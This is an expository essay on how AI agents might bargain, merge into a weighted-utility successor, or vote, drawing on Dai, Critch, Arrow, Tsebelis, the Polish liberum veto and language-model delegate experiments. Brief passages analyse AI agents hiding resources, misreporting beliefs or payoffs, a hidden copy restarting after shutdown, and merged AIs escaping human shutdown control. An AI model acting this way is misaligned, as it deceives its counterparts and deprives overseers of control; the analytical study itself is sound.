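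Dai noticed the difficulty within two months of his first message. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined one AI that gets one unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets one unit if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor that adds up the two utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the other goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would agree if the successor gave each goal about a 50% chance, but an agent that maximises expected utility always considers at least one of two outcomes as good as a coin toss between them. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an irrational one.

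As a remedy, a later contributor to the forum discussions proposed that the agents agree on a lottery over weights, instead of the weights themselves, and draw from it once. In the 10-unit example, a fair coin could decide which agent gets the larger weight, so each would expect 5 units. If the first agent had a 60% chance of getting the larger weight, the expected shares would be 6 and 4. The successor maximises an ordinary weighted sum after the draw, so it doesn't have to be irrational.

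The agents have to hand over their resources before the draw. The loser gets nothing, which may be worse than its fallback, so it would back out if it still could.

The two agents don't need a lottery if each values extra units less as it gets more. For example, if the utility of x units is √x, a successor that weights the agents' utilities by 0.6 and 0.4 gives them about 6.9 and 3.1 of 10 units. A lottery would be worse for both agents here, since an even split gives each a utility of 2.24, while a coin toss for all 10 units gives each an expected utility of only 1.58.

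Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests bending a flat frontier slightly by adjusting the utility functions. If the successor values an agent's x units at x − 0.01x² instead of x, equal weights produce an even split, and weights of roughly 0.511 and 0.489 produce a 6/4 split. The agents can then target a particular division, but they have to set the weights very precisely.

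### Agents that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires shared probabilities, which the two AIs in Dai's second example lack. They find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 utils and is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. An attempt costs a dollar, which is worth 2 utils to each AI. Separately, each would try its combination, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, value an attempt at 1.35 utils and leave the safe shut, so the AIs would refuse to merge.

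Even rational agents may not settle a disagreement like this before they build anything, because they may have started from different priors, meaning the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. Robert Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior cannot disagree about a probability if their current beliefs are common knowledge between them. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the assumption of a common prior extremely unrealistic for people. Two AIs trained by different companies on different data may not share one either.

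Critch's theorem covers agents that know each other's beliefs exactly and still disagree. Before the successor has observed anything, a plan is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights, where E₁ is an average that uses the first agent's probabilities and E₂ one that uses the second's. Each average is a sum over the things the successor might observe. We can therefore work out the best plan one observation at a time. After observing o, the successor should choose the action that maximises

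w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

P₁(o) is the probability the first agent gave to o in advance. The successor must therefore judge each agent's prospects by that agent's own beliefs, and multiply each agent's weight by the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agents have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's special case.

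In the example of the safe, suppose an AI keeps the contents only if its own guess is right. The successor should then value each attempt at 2.7 utils for the AI that proposed it, so it tries both combinations.

Suppose Forecast and Prover have equal weights in the successor. Forecast puts the chance of a power cut tomorrow at 0.8, and Prover puts it at 0.2. If the power fails, the update changes Forecast's weight to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Prover's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If both agents then make the same forecasts again, a second power cut moves the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a day without one returns them to 0.5 each.

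This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it also changes whose goal the successor pursues. It works like a bet that both agents are glad to make. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They can tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting the cake in half.

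No successor with fixed weights can carry out this plan, because its choice doesn't depend on the cake's colour. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and divides the cake if her weight is in between. Under Critch's rule, the robot starts with equal weights and changes them to 0.9 and 0.1 if it sees that the cake is red.

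The two expectations add up to 54, but the robot can deliver at most 40 in total. Someone who thought red and green were equally likely would value the plan at only 15 for each side, less than an even split would give. Critch told Filan that he did not mean the result as advice, and that the process it describes can lead to many bad outcomes. He cares about Pareto-optimality mainly because a plan that wastes possible gains may give one side less than its fallback and needlessly end the talks.

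A successor could try to combine the agents' beliefs into one set of probabilities instead of letting them bet. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, study this problem for a group with shared values and add two impossibility results to those already known. They argue that a group should update its combined probabilities on evidence as an individual does, which limits the ways it can combine beliefs. Averaging the members' probabilities again after each observation, with the same weights, generally breaks this requirement. To meet it, the group has to shift the weights towards the better predictor, as in Critch's theorem, even though its members' goals don't conflict.

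### What the loser of a bet can do

Suppose the cake looks red. Bob gets nothing, and half a cake would now be better for him. He may still think the bet was a good one, but an agent with a fixed goal judges its options by what it can still get. If he still controlled his share of the resources, he would have a reason to withdraw it and demand a new deal.

In a full merger Bob can't do this. He gave his resources to the successor before it looked at the cake, and his goal now has a weight of only 0.1. Dividing the cake scores 20 on the successor's scale, and giving it all to Alice scores 27. The successor prefers to give Alice the whole cake, so it doesn't need a promise to hold it to that choice when Bob complains.

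His weight can recover if he predicts later events better than Alice does, unless it has reached zero. Desai, Critch and Russell's *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (NeurIPS 2018) shows how quickly a weight can reach zero. In the paper, an agent moves around a grid on behalf of two parties, called principals. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery, so a move fails with probability 0.2.

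When every move worked, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8, so eight of them multiply the odds by about six. When the ground was in fact slippery, the first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero at once and nothing later could restore it. An agent entering such a merger should therefore avoid being completely certain of anything the successor might observe.

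Desai and colleagues recognised that a losing principal might want to end the cooperation. From each position along the route, they ran 100 simulations based on that principal's beliefs and averaged the results to estimate the reward it could still expect. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. The first principal's expected reward collapsed after the first failed move. The simulated principals could not leave, so the experiment shows when a principal might want to but not what it would do.

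That question matters more for the people and countries Critch had in mind than for AIs that shut down after the handover. A couple who share a household robot still exist after the robot has sided with one of them, and the partner it sided against can switch it off. To avoid this, they can limit how far the weights move so that neither partner ever expects less than their fallback, but they would then give up some bets that both found attractive beforehand.

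In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski (2021) interprets the update as a betting pool in which every member divides its weight between the possible events according to its beliefs. Before the power cut, Forecast would stake 0.4 on a cut and 0.1 against, and Prover would stake 0.1 on a cut and 0.4 against. Those who backed the right event then share the whole pool in proportion to their stakes, which again gives Forecast 0.8 and Prover 0.2. Demski points out that these bets may not make sense for each member individually, because a small change in weight often makes no difference to what the successor does. In the cake example, Alice's weight matters only when it crosses 1/3 or 2/3. A selfish gambler would ignore bets that couldn't move their weight across one of these points and think hard about those that could.

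Demski concludes that the members bet for the common good. Agents with fixed goals don't need that motive, because they accept or reject the whole plan before the successor starts rather than choosing each bet separately. Bob accepts the plan because he prefers an expected 27 to 20.

### Setting the weights and checking the successor

The agents have to agree on the weights before they can merge, so they still face the dispute over how to divide the gains. According to *Gains from trade*, people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, investigated whether there was a single way to resolve negotiations or merge moral theories. A weighted sum seemed the right form, but every way of choosing the weights had problems.

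Even equal weights don't determine how a successor should divide its time until the agents agree on units. If Prover completes three lemmas an hour and Forecast one regional forecast, a successor that adds up lemmas and forecasts gives Prover all the 54 hours it can use and leaves Forecast 46. If it counts lemmas in batches of four, it gives Forecast all 100 hours. The agents can avoid arguing about units by choosing an outcome with Nash's rule or another bargaining rule, then working out which weights or lottery would produce it. But Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that his theorem doesn't solve. Alice may exaggerate her fallback to get a larger starting weight, or misstate her beliefs to make the successor's decisions seem to matter more to her.

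Dai's claim that the agents need to check the successor only once is more convincing for a program written line by line than for a neural network. Building the successor jointly helps, since both sides can inspect the training data and watch the whole process. But training a network to maximise a weighted sum doesn't guarantee that it will end up with that goal. If it learns a different one, the agency costs that Dai hoped to avoid return. Neither parent is left to correct the mistake, whereas agents that signed a treaty could abandon it if it went wrong.

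Another objection is that real AI systems may have no utility functions to combine. In the forum discussions, defenders of the proposal replied that two AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode what they want, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They also argued that AIs whose goals were easy to isolate could merge and so outcompete the others. Even without explicit utility functions, two AIs could negotiate over a successor whose values were a compromise.

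These replies concern AIs that don't exist yet. Current language models rank outcomes somewhat inconsistently, and on a flat frontier a small error in either agent's utilities can change who gets everything. The fallback, a successor whose values are a rough compromise between the two agents', is more plausible. But it lacks the exact guarantees of Harsanyi and Critch, so each agent would have to judge whether the compromise was good enough.

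Human control may rule out some mergers. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, Dai considers an AI that lets people shut down or change both itself and any successor it builds. It seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that doesn't allow this, because their joint successor couldn't both obey a shutdown order and resist it. Dai worried that such an AI would be at a disadvantage against rivals that were free to merge.

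He also used the idea to argue against the economist Robin Hanson, who had claimed that people could live safely among far more capable robots if both used the same law to keep the peace. AIs that merged would need no law among themselves, so they would have less reason to preserve a law that also protected people. Anyone left out of the merger has no weight in the successor's goal unless one of the merging AIs already cared about them.

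### A rejecter before the handover

Once both agents have handed everything over and shut down, it no longer matters whether either considered the merger legitimate. Until then, both must consent, and an agent that considers the merger illegitimate can exploit this requirement in several ways.

An agent can hold back some of its resources from the merger. Suppose each agent has 50 machines, and a machine produces 1 unit on its own or 1.2 in the merged system, with the merged system's output shared equally. If both agents hand over all their machines, each gets 60 units. If one hides ten, the merged system produces 108 units and each agent gets 54, but the agent that hid machines gets another 10 from them, for a total of 64. If both hide ten, each gets 58, which is less than if both had been honest but more than the 50 each would produce separately.

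The merger can also take too long. If building the successor takes two nights, Prover's new hardware arrives before the handover, so Forecast has the same reason to fight tonight as it would without a merger.

Another participant in the forum discussions suggested building the successor at a site that both agents monitor and transferring resources to it gradually, so that any cheating by one agent would benefit the other. If the steps were small enough, neither agent could gain much by stopping partway. Gradual transfer works less well if the successor becomes useful only when it has most of the resources, or if one step gives an agent a decisive advantage. It also doesn't address machines that one agent has without the other's knowledge.

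SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) includes a looser version, in which the members stay separate. One speaker says that the Minds, the powerful AIs that run spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, have something like merged values. If one Mind began doing something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it. This works only if there are enough loyal members to overpower the one that breaks away, and with only two agents, the honest one has no allies.

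A spare copy of one of the agents is the hardest thing to rule out. A copy needs only storage and could restart after the official shutdown with its old goal intact. It would control very little at first, but it would know a great deal about the successor and have no reason to accept the merger its original had agreed to.

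## Three delegates vote on one offer

A merger requires each agent to give up its separate existence. Agents that refuse can vote instead. Voting adds little with two agents, since a majority requires both to agree, but with three agents, two can outvote the third.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had language models play out such votes. The models act as three delegates, each prompted to get the best payoff for its own group. One delegate, the proposer, chooses the only offer that goes to a vote. In the simplest version, another delegate, here called the requester, can first ask publicly for a particular plan, but the proposer can ignore the request. All three then vote. If the offer fails, each group gets its fallback.

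### A compromise that never reached the ballot

The first game Ali describes had four plans, and an offer needed all three votes to pass:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third delegate | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Proposer's compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Exclusive plan | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requester asked for the compromise, which would have given it 58 points. The proposer instead offered the exclusive plan, under which the requester's group would have lost 9 points. The requester voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone got the fallback.

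The proposer failed by the standard of its own goal. The exclusive plan would have given it 36 points more than the fallback, and its own compromise would have given it 16 more. Offering the exclusive plan was therefore the better bet only if the requester had at least a 44% chance of voting for it. But the requester had instructions to maximise its payoff and had just asked for something else. The proposer got 41 points, but a completely selfish proposer could have got 57 by working out how the others would vote.

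The requester was the only delegate that had suggested a plan all three had reason to accept, though someone who saw only the ballots would blame it for blocking a deal.

### Majority rule and unanimity

To compare voting rules, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 18 games with eight plans each. The delegates' interests aligned in six games. The other 12 were conflict games, in which exactly one plan benefited all three groups. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two delegates made counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran the final-offer stage twice, with and without the messages that accompanied the counteroffers. This gave 24 final votes on conflict games under each rule.

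Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group with less than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both left every group better off than its fallback. Unanimity usually produced no deal, but this still protected the worst-off groups, who would have preferred no deal to the majority's deals. Across all 18 games, the lowest payoff was about 5 points higher under unanimity, on a scale of 0 to 100.

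In the conflict games under unanimity, delegates could block a bad plan but rarely had the chance to approve the compromise. The proposer put it to a final vote only twice, and it passed both times. The other delegates didn't name it in any of their 24 counteroffers. Vetoes therefore don't fully explain the 22 missed agreements.

### Showing the proposer who gains

Ali then went back to the 12 conflict games under unanimity and asked for new final offers, without holding votes on them. With the standard instructions, the proposer chose the compromise once. It chose the compromise nine times when the prompt included a count of the groups that would gain from each plan, a reminder of how many votes an offer needed, and an instruction to assume that delegates vote for gains and against losses.

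The main experiment used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 new games built like the one in the table. In each game, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain under each plan, as shown in the table's last column. The delegates reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 31 of the 60 games with these counts and in 6 without them. Twenty-six games ended in such an agreement only with the counts, and one game did only without them. The increase with the counts is 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5.

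An earlier set of 60 games showed a larger increase, from 1 to 37. In those games, only the proposer that saw the counts got the reminder about three votes, so either the counts or the reminder could have helped.

The voters made no mistakes in the main experiment. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requester rejected all 83 that would have reduced its points. Their task was easy, since the prompt showed each voter its payoff under the offer next to its fallback, and Ali had screened the model to check that it could make such choices.

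The proposers did less well than the increase suggests. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking a plan at random would have offered a mutual gain half the time, about as often as the proposers did with the counts. Without the counts, the proposers did far worse than random, presumably because they favored the plan with the highest payoff for themselves. Putting every request to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games. Ali points out both comparisons but did not test either.

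It is also unclear what the proposer learned from the counts. It may have worked out how the others would vote, or it may just have picked a plan marked with a 3. The second explanation fits one detail better. When the proposers with counts offered a mutual gain, they chose the requester's compromise 17 times and their own 14 times, although their own was always worth more to them.

This is one author's study of two models, with the same model playing all three delegates in each game. Everyone knew the payoffs, and the proposer made a single final offer from a short list. Ali tested the counts with binding votes on only one model and only under unanimity. Ali also based the later experiments on the earlier results and did not apply a statistical correction for the whole series. A stronger model might work out the votes without help and miss fewer agreements. The more durable finding is that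 a group can miss every deal its members would accept even when the veto works as intended.

### Why a majority can undo any division

In the four-plan game, the exclusive plan would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, so the result is stable, though harsh for the requester. If the agents can divide a resource however they like, majority rule has no stable result.

Suppose Forecast, Prover and Archive vote on how to divide 100 machine-hours, and two votes are enough to replace one division with another:

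| Current division (Forecast, Prover, Archive) | Replacement | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | Forecast and Archive |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 45, 55) | Prover and Archive |
| (0, 45, 55) | (50, 50, 0) | Forecast and Prover |

After three votes the agents are back at the first division, although each agent always voted for the division that gave it more hours. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Each agent's preferences are consistent, but a majority prefers the second division to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

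A more generous offer wouldn't end the cycle. In any division of the 100 hours, at least one agent gets something, and the other two can vote to take its hours and share them. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to decide could replace with something all its members prefer. Here the core is empty, because two agents can always replace a division with one they both prefer.

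If a change needs all three votes, each agent has a veto, and every division that uses all the hours is in the core, because giving one agent more hours means giving another fewer. If a change needs two votes, including Forecast's, Forecast alone has a veto, and the only division in the core gives Forecast all 100 hours. If Prover held any hours, Forecast and Archive could vote to split them, and Forecast and Prover could do the same with any hours Archive held.

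When the core is empty, voting may still end because the agents run out of time or a rule limits the number of proposals. In that case, the agents' preferences alone can't explain where they stop, so we have to look at the procedure.

### The power to choose what goes to a vote

Suppose the agents vote first between (50, 50, 0) and (60, 0, 40), and the winner then faces (0, 45, 55). If each agent always votes for the division it prefers of the two, (60, 0, 40) wins the first vote and (0, 45, 55) wins the second. In this cycle, whichever division enters last wins, so the agent that sets the order can choose the result, an ability called agenda power.

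Agents that think ahead can defeat this particular voting order. Forecast can see that (60, 0, 40) would lose the final vote, leaving Forecast with nothing, while (50, 50, 0) would win. So it votes against the division it likes best, and it and Prover end up with 50 hours each. But foresight doesn't remove agenda power, because each of the three possible orders still produces a different winner when all three agents think ahead.

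An agenda setter can gain much more when the voters are short-sighted. Starting from an almost even division of (34, 33, 33), Forecast proposes (50, 50, 0), and Prover votes for it. Forecast then proposes (98, 0, 2), and Archive votes for that because 2 hours are better than none. If Forecast can end the session there, it keeps 98 hours. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when proposals can vary in more than one respect and no proposal beats all the others, an agenda setter can usually lead short-sighted voters from any starting point to any outcome.

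A proposer that makes the only offer can get most of the hours in a single round of voting. Suppose each agent gets 20 hours if the offer fails. If Forecast needs one other vote, it can offer Prover 21 hours, give Archive nothing and keep 79. If it needs both votes, it must offer each of them 21 hours and keeps 58. Unanimity saves Archive from a loss, but Forecast still takes 38 of the 40 hours that an agreement adds. The others could get more only by convincing Forecast that they would reject a small gain, which requires the kind of commitment Alice and Bob tried to make.

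Taking turns doesn't necessarily help. Fatima and Wooldridge, in *Multilateral Bargaining for Resource Division*, analyse agents that make proposals in a fixed order until a deadline, after which nobody gets anything. Suppose Forecast, Prover and Archive each have one turn, in that order, and two votes are enough. We can work backwards from the deadline:

1. In the last round Archive can claim everything, because the others get nothing if they refuse.
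2. In the round before, Prover can claim everything with Forecast's vote, because Forecast would get nothing by waiting.
3. In the opening round, Forecast can claim everything with Archive's vote, because Archive would get nothing if Prover made the next proposal.

So the agent that proposes first takes the whole resource. This assumes that an agent votes yes when it has nothing to gain by refusing, though offering it a tiny share would also secure its vote. Fatima and Wooldridge show that an agent with a veto always gets a share, while an agent without one gets nothing unless it proposes first. Otherwise, the number of votes an agent holds makes no difference. In one of their examples, two agents with vetoes get about half each and the third agent gets nothing.

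### What voting rules cannot do

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. Two theorems limit what any rule can achieve.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive group ranking whatever the members' rankings are.
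- If every member prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- How the group ranks x and y depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority rule fails the first condition because it can produce cycles. Counting points fails another because adding an option can change how the existing options rank against each other. Suppose each agent gives two points to its favourite of the three divisions in the cycle, one to the next and none to the last. All three divisions tie with three points each. Now add (49, 49, 2) to the list and let the agents award three, two, one and no points. Of the original three divisions, the two that give Forecast the most hours now have five points each and (0, 45, 55) has four, although every agent ranks the original three as before.

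Arrow's theorem therefore rules out treating a group as one agent whose consistent ranking comes from its members' rankings in this way. It still allows good group decisions. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of utilities ranks outcomes consistently because it uses how much each agent values an outcome, which rankings leave out.

The problem also disappears for some questions. Suppose the agents are voting on how many machines to keep in reserve. Forecast wants 4, Prover wants 6 and Archive wants 12, and each prefers numbers closer to its own. Then 6 beats every other number in a majority vote. Dividing a resource among the three agents is harder because the possible divisions can't be put in a single order where each agent prefers those closer to its favorite.

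The second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and members may rank them in any way, such a rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a member gain by misreporting its ranking. Forecast misreported its ranking when it voted against (60, 0, 40).

The theorem implies that any general-purpose voting rule will sometimes give an agent a reason to lie. That matters more for agents with fixed goals than for people, who may vote honestly on principle. An agent whose goal gives no weight to honesty will cast whichever ballot it expects to serve that goal best. Lying may not help in a given vote, though, and an agent often needs to know a good deal about the others to do it well. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance, such as letting a randomly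 chosen member decide.

A single vote between an offer and the fallback has only two possible results, so each delegate does best by voting honestly. The delegates in Ali's main experiment always voted honestly. Strategy mattered earlier, when one delegate chose the offer.

### More vetoes, fewer changes

Giving every member a veto ends the cycle, but it also makes existing arrangements harder to change. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that a government's potential for policy change falls as the number of veto players rises and as their positions move further apart.

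A proposal can replace the status quo only if every veto player prefers it, so adding a veto player can rule out some possible changes but can't add any.

Suppose the cluster now keeps 10 machines in reserve, and the agents' ideal numbers are still 4, 6 and 12. If only Forecast must consent to a change, any number from 0 to 9 could replace 10. If Prover must consent too, only 3 to 9 are possible, because 0 and 1 are farther from its ideal than 10 is, and 2 is equally far. If Archive also has a veto, no change is possible, because Archive wants more than 10 and the other two want fewer. Under majority rule, Forecast and Prover could still choose any number from 3 to 9.

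Adding a veto doesn't always reduce the number of changes that can pass. If a fourth agent wanted 5 machines in reserve, it would accept every change that both Forecast and Prover accept, so giving it a veto would block none of them. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls such a member "absorbed". Ten agents with nearly the same goal may therefore be able to agree on more changes than two agents with opposed goals.

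Tsebelis also points out that a majority can create new veto players by forming a stable alliance. In a parliament of five equal parties, any three can pass a law. If the same three always govern together, each of them can block a change, so far fewer changes are possible. An alliance among agents could end a majority cycle in the same way, but agents outside the alliance would be worse off.

His real-world example of removing vetoes is the European Community, whose governments had by convention made decisions unanimously in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires more than a simple majority. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed and Europe completed its single market within five years. The governments had also agreed that they wanted a single market, so the voting rule alone doesn't explain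 the result.

The theory doesn't imply that change is good, and someone who likes the status quo has reason to welcome more vetoes. But a system that can't change isn't necessarily safe. Tsebelis argues that judges or officials may then make policy instead, or someone may replace the government or the whole regime. The theory also doesn't predict which of the possible changes will happen. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) notes that such a prediction requires knowing who makes the proposals.

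### The liberum veto

From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, by declaring that he did not allow it to continue. This liberum veto, or free veto, also cancelled everything the Sejm had already passed in that session, because Polish law treated the acts of one session as a single whole.

The rule was based on the principle that all nobles were equal. Each deputy answered to the local assembly of nobles that had elected him, so outvoting even one assembly seemed to violate that principle. The veto also restrained the king, and some scholars credit it with helping to protect religious tolerance and limited government.

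For a long time the liberum veto did little damage, because other deputies persuaded or frightened objectors into backing down. In 1652 one deputy refused to let the Sejm sit beyond its time limit, and the others accepted his objection. In 1669 a deputy broke up a Sejm before it had finished its business, and in 1688 a Sejm collapsed before it had chosen its presiding officer. Of the roughly 150 Sejms that met between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of those failures to the veto. During about thirty years around the reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any legislation.

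Such a rule is fragile in a large assembly. If each of 150 members has an independent 1% chance of objecting, all of them consent only 22% of the time. The real situation was worse because Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to break up sessions, and buying one deputy was enough. A bribed deputy wanted the talks to fail, so the others could not win him over with a better law. Because his veto cancelled the whole session, it was also worth more to a buyer than a veto over one law would have been.

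When the unanimity rule kept the Sejm from acting, the nobles could form a confederation, a recognised political association with its own procedures, and hold the Sejm under those procedures. A confederated Sejm decided by majority, so the liberum veto didn't apply. Sometimes all the members of the Sejm joined the confederation to avoid the veto.

Reforms in the 1760s allowed majority votes on most economic and tax matters, though conservatives with foreign support defended the veto on other questions. A confederated Sejm abolished it in the Constitution of 3 May 1791. An ordinary Sejm would have found this far harder, because any deputy could have vetoed the change. Under pressure from Russia and Prussia, another confederated Sejm undid the constitution in 1793 and approved the loss of more territory, and the Commonwealth disappeared two years later.

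Historians commonly name the veto as a major cause of the collapse, but powerful neighbours would have been dangerous under any voting rule. The majority procedure used to get around the veto had made reform possible, but it also let foreign powers reverse the reform once they could pressure enough deputies.

### Six specialists reject every proposal

Software agents can reach the same deadlock without bribery or ill will. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) asked six language-model modules to approve or reject procedures that would let the machines in a computer network agree even if fewer than a third of them were faulty or malicious. Three modules ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. Each judged the procedures by its own speciality, such as novelty, simplicity, efficiency or the quality of the proofs.

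All six designs met the study's basic technical requirements, but the modules approved none of them when the vote had to be unanimous. Modules concerned with proofs objected to the efficient designs, those concerned with efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs, and those concerned with simplicity objected to new mechanisms.

The researchers then tried other rules on the same designs:

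| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto | 0 of 6 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rule designed by the modules | 2 of 6 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 of 6 |

Averaging the scores removed the deadlock because high scores from some modules could outweigh any objection. But it also meant that no module could stop a design, no matter how serious a flaw it found.

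The modules' own rule lies between these extremes. It rejects a design if another scores at least as high with every module and higher with at least one, or if any module scores it too far below that module's favourite. The remaining designs go through a limited number of rounds, and the support they need gradually falls. A module can still block a design, but only with a specific technical objection that the others can check and try to answer. For the revision, five of the six modules approved changes to the rule's settings, and one more design then passed.

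De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each rule once and describe the study as a test of feasibility. They measured how many designs passed, not whether the right ones did, so accepting three is not necessarily better than accepting two or none. They asked the modules for a rule that would accept more designs than unanimity did, so it is unsurprising that more passed.

The deadlock also differs from a failure to bargain, because each module vetoed designs that fell short of its own standard without comparing them with having no design at all. Such a standard is closer to a fixed demand than to a fixed goal. If each module had compared the designs with a bad fallback, several might have won unanimous approval.

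Requiring reasons for an objection should work well among modules trying to find flaws. But a module whose only goal was to block a rival's design could keep inventing technical objections or refuse to acknowledge the answers. The researchers did not test the rule with modules that tried to manipulate it.

### Getting compromises onto the ballot

If the main problem is that nobody puts an acceptable plan to a vote, relaxing the veto may be the wrong fix. Relaxing it would have let Ali's exclusive plan pass and left the requester worse off. The group could instead change how it chooses which offers to vote on.

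Showing the proposer how many groups gain is the easiest change to make, and the only one Ali tested with binding votes. It requires honest information about everyone's payoffs. If the counts came from the delegates' own reports, the requester could falsely claim that it would lose under the proposer's compromise, and the proposer would see a count of 2 for that compromise.

A stronger change is to put every request to a vote automatically. In the four-plan game, the requester's compromise would presumably have passed, because the proposer prefers 51 points to 41. But this rule mostly transfers agenda power to the requester. If the proposer expects a vote on its own compromise next, it has a reason to reject 51 and wait for 57. The requester can reject 47 for the same reason, so the two would again be making competing demands.

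The delegates could instead mark all the plans they would accept and let a fixed rule choose among those that all three had marked. Nash's rule extends to three delegates by multiplying their three gains. The product is 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880 for the requester's compromise and 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 for the proposer's, so the rule favours the requester's. A proposer that knows this would do better to mark only its own compromise. If the requester also marked only its own, no plan would have three marks and everyone would get the fallback. Given Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, a cleverer rule is unlikely to remove the incentive to withhold marks.

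Adding options may help more than changing how the delegates choose among the existing ones. The exclusive plan produces 181 points in total, more than either compromise. If the proposer could transfer 10 of its 77 points to the requester, the payoffs would be 67, 43 and 71. All three groups would gain, and the proposer would do better than under either compromise. Ali's delegates had no way to transfer points.

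An AI system could also write compromises that nobody has thought of. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulated 10 to 1,000 agents that had to agree on a sentence about dealing with global warming. Each agent began with its own ideal sentence. In every round, a mediator proposed a new sentence to two groups of agents, and the members that liked it formed a larger group around it. This continued until one group contained a majority of the agents.

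The mediator combined GPT-3.5 with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. When the model wrote ten compromises and the program picked the one closest to a weighted average of the two groups' positions, a majority formed after about five rounds on average. It took 7.5 rounds when the model wrote only one compromise and about 42 when it wrote a random sentence.

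This suggests that a language model can quickly find sentences between two positions, at least as the program measures distance, but it is weak evidence that real opponents would accept them. The simulated agents generally approved a sentence if it was close enough to their ideal, and the mediator knew every agent's ideal. None of them lied about what it wanted or held out for a better draft. Briman and colleagues list strategic behaviour as a question for later work. Measured distance can also miss what matters to a delegate, since adding the word "not" may reverse the policy while only slightly changing the sentence's position.

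The simulations also stopped once a majority agreed, so a large minority could have rejected the final sentence. The model can require full consensus, but the researchers didn't simulate that.

Whoever controls the mediator has agenda power too. Both compromises in the four-plan game benefit everyone, but the requester gets 58 points from one and 47 from the other. A drafting system that always proposed compromises like the second would look neutral because all its proposals would pass unanimously. The delegates could reduce this risk by letting each side use its own drafting system, but they would still need a way to choose among the drafts.

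### When the outvoted delegate rejects the vote

Under a unanimity rule, a delegate that considers the vote illegitimate can block the offer by voting no. It ends up no worse off than its fallback, and the others may be unable to tell whether it objects to the offer or to the whole arrangement. Under majority rule, the other two can outvote it, and it then has to decide whether to comply.

Ali's experiments can't show what a language model would do at that point, because the software carried out each result and no delegate could refuse to hand over its points. Suppose instead that the requester could leave the group for good and take its fallback in every later round. It has just lost 9 points under the exclusive plan, so leaving would benefit it immediately.

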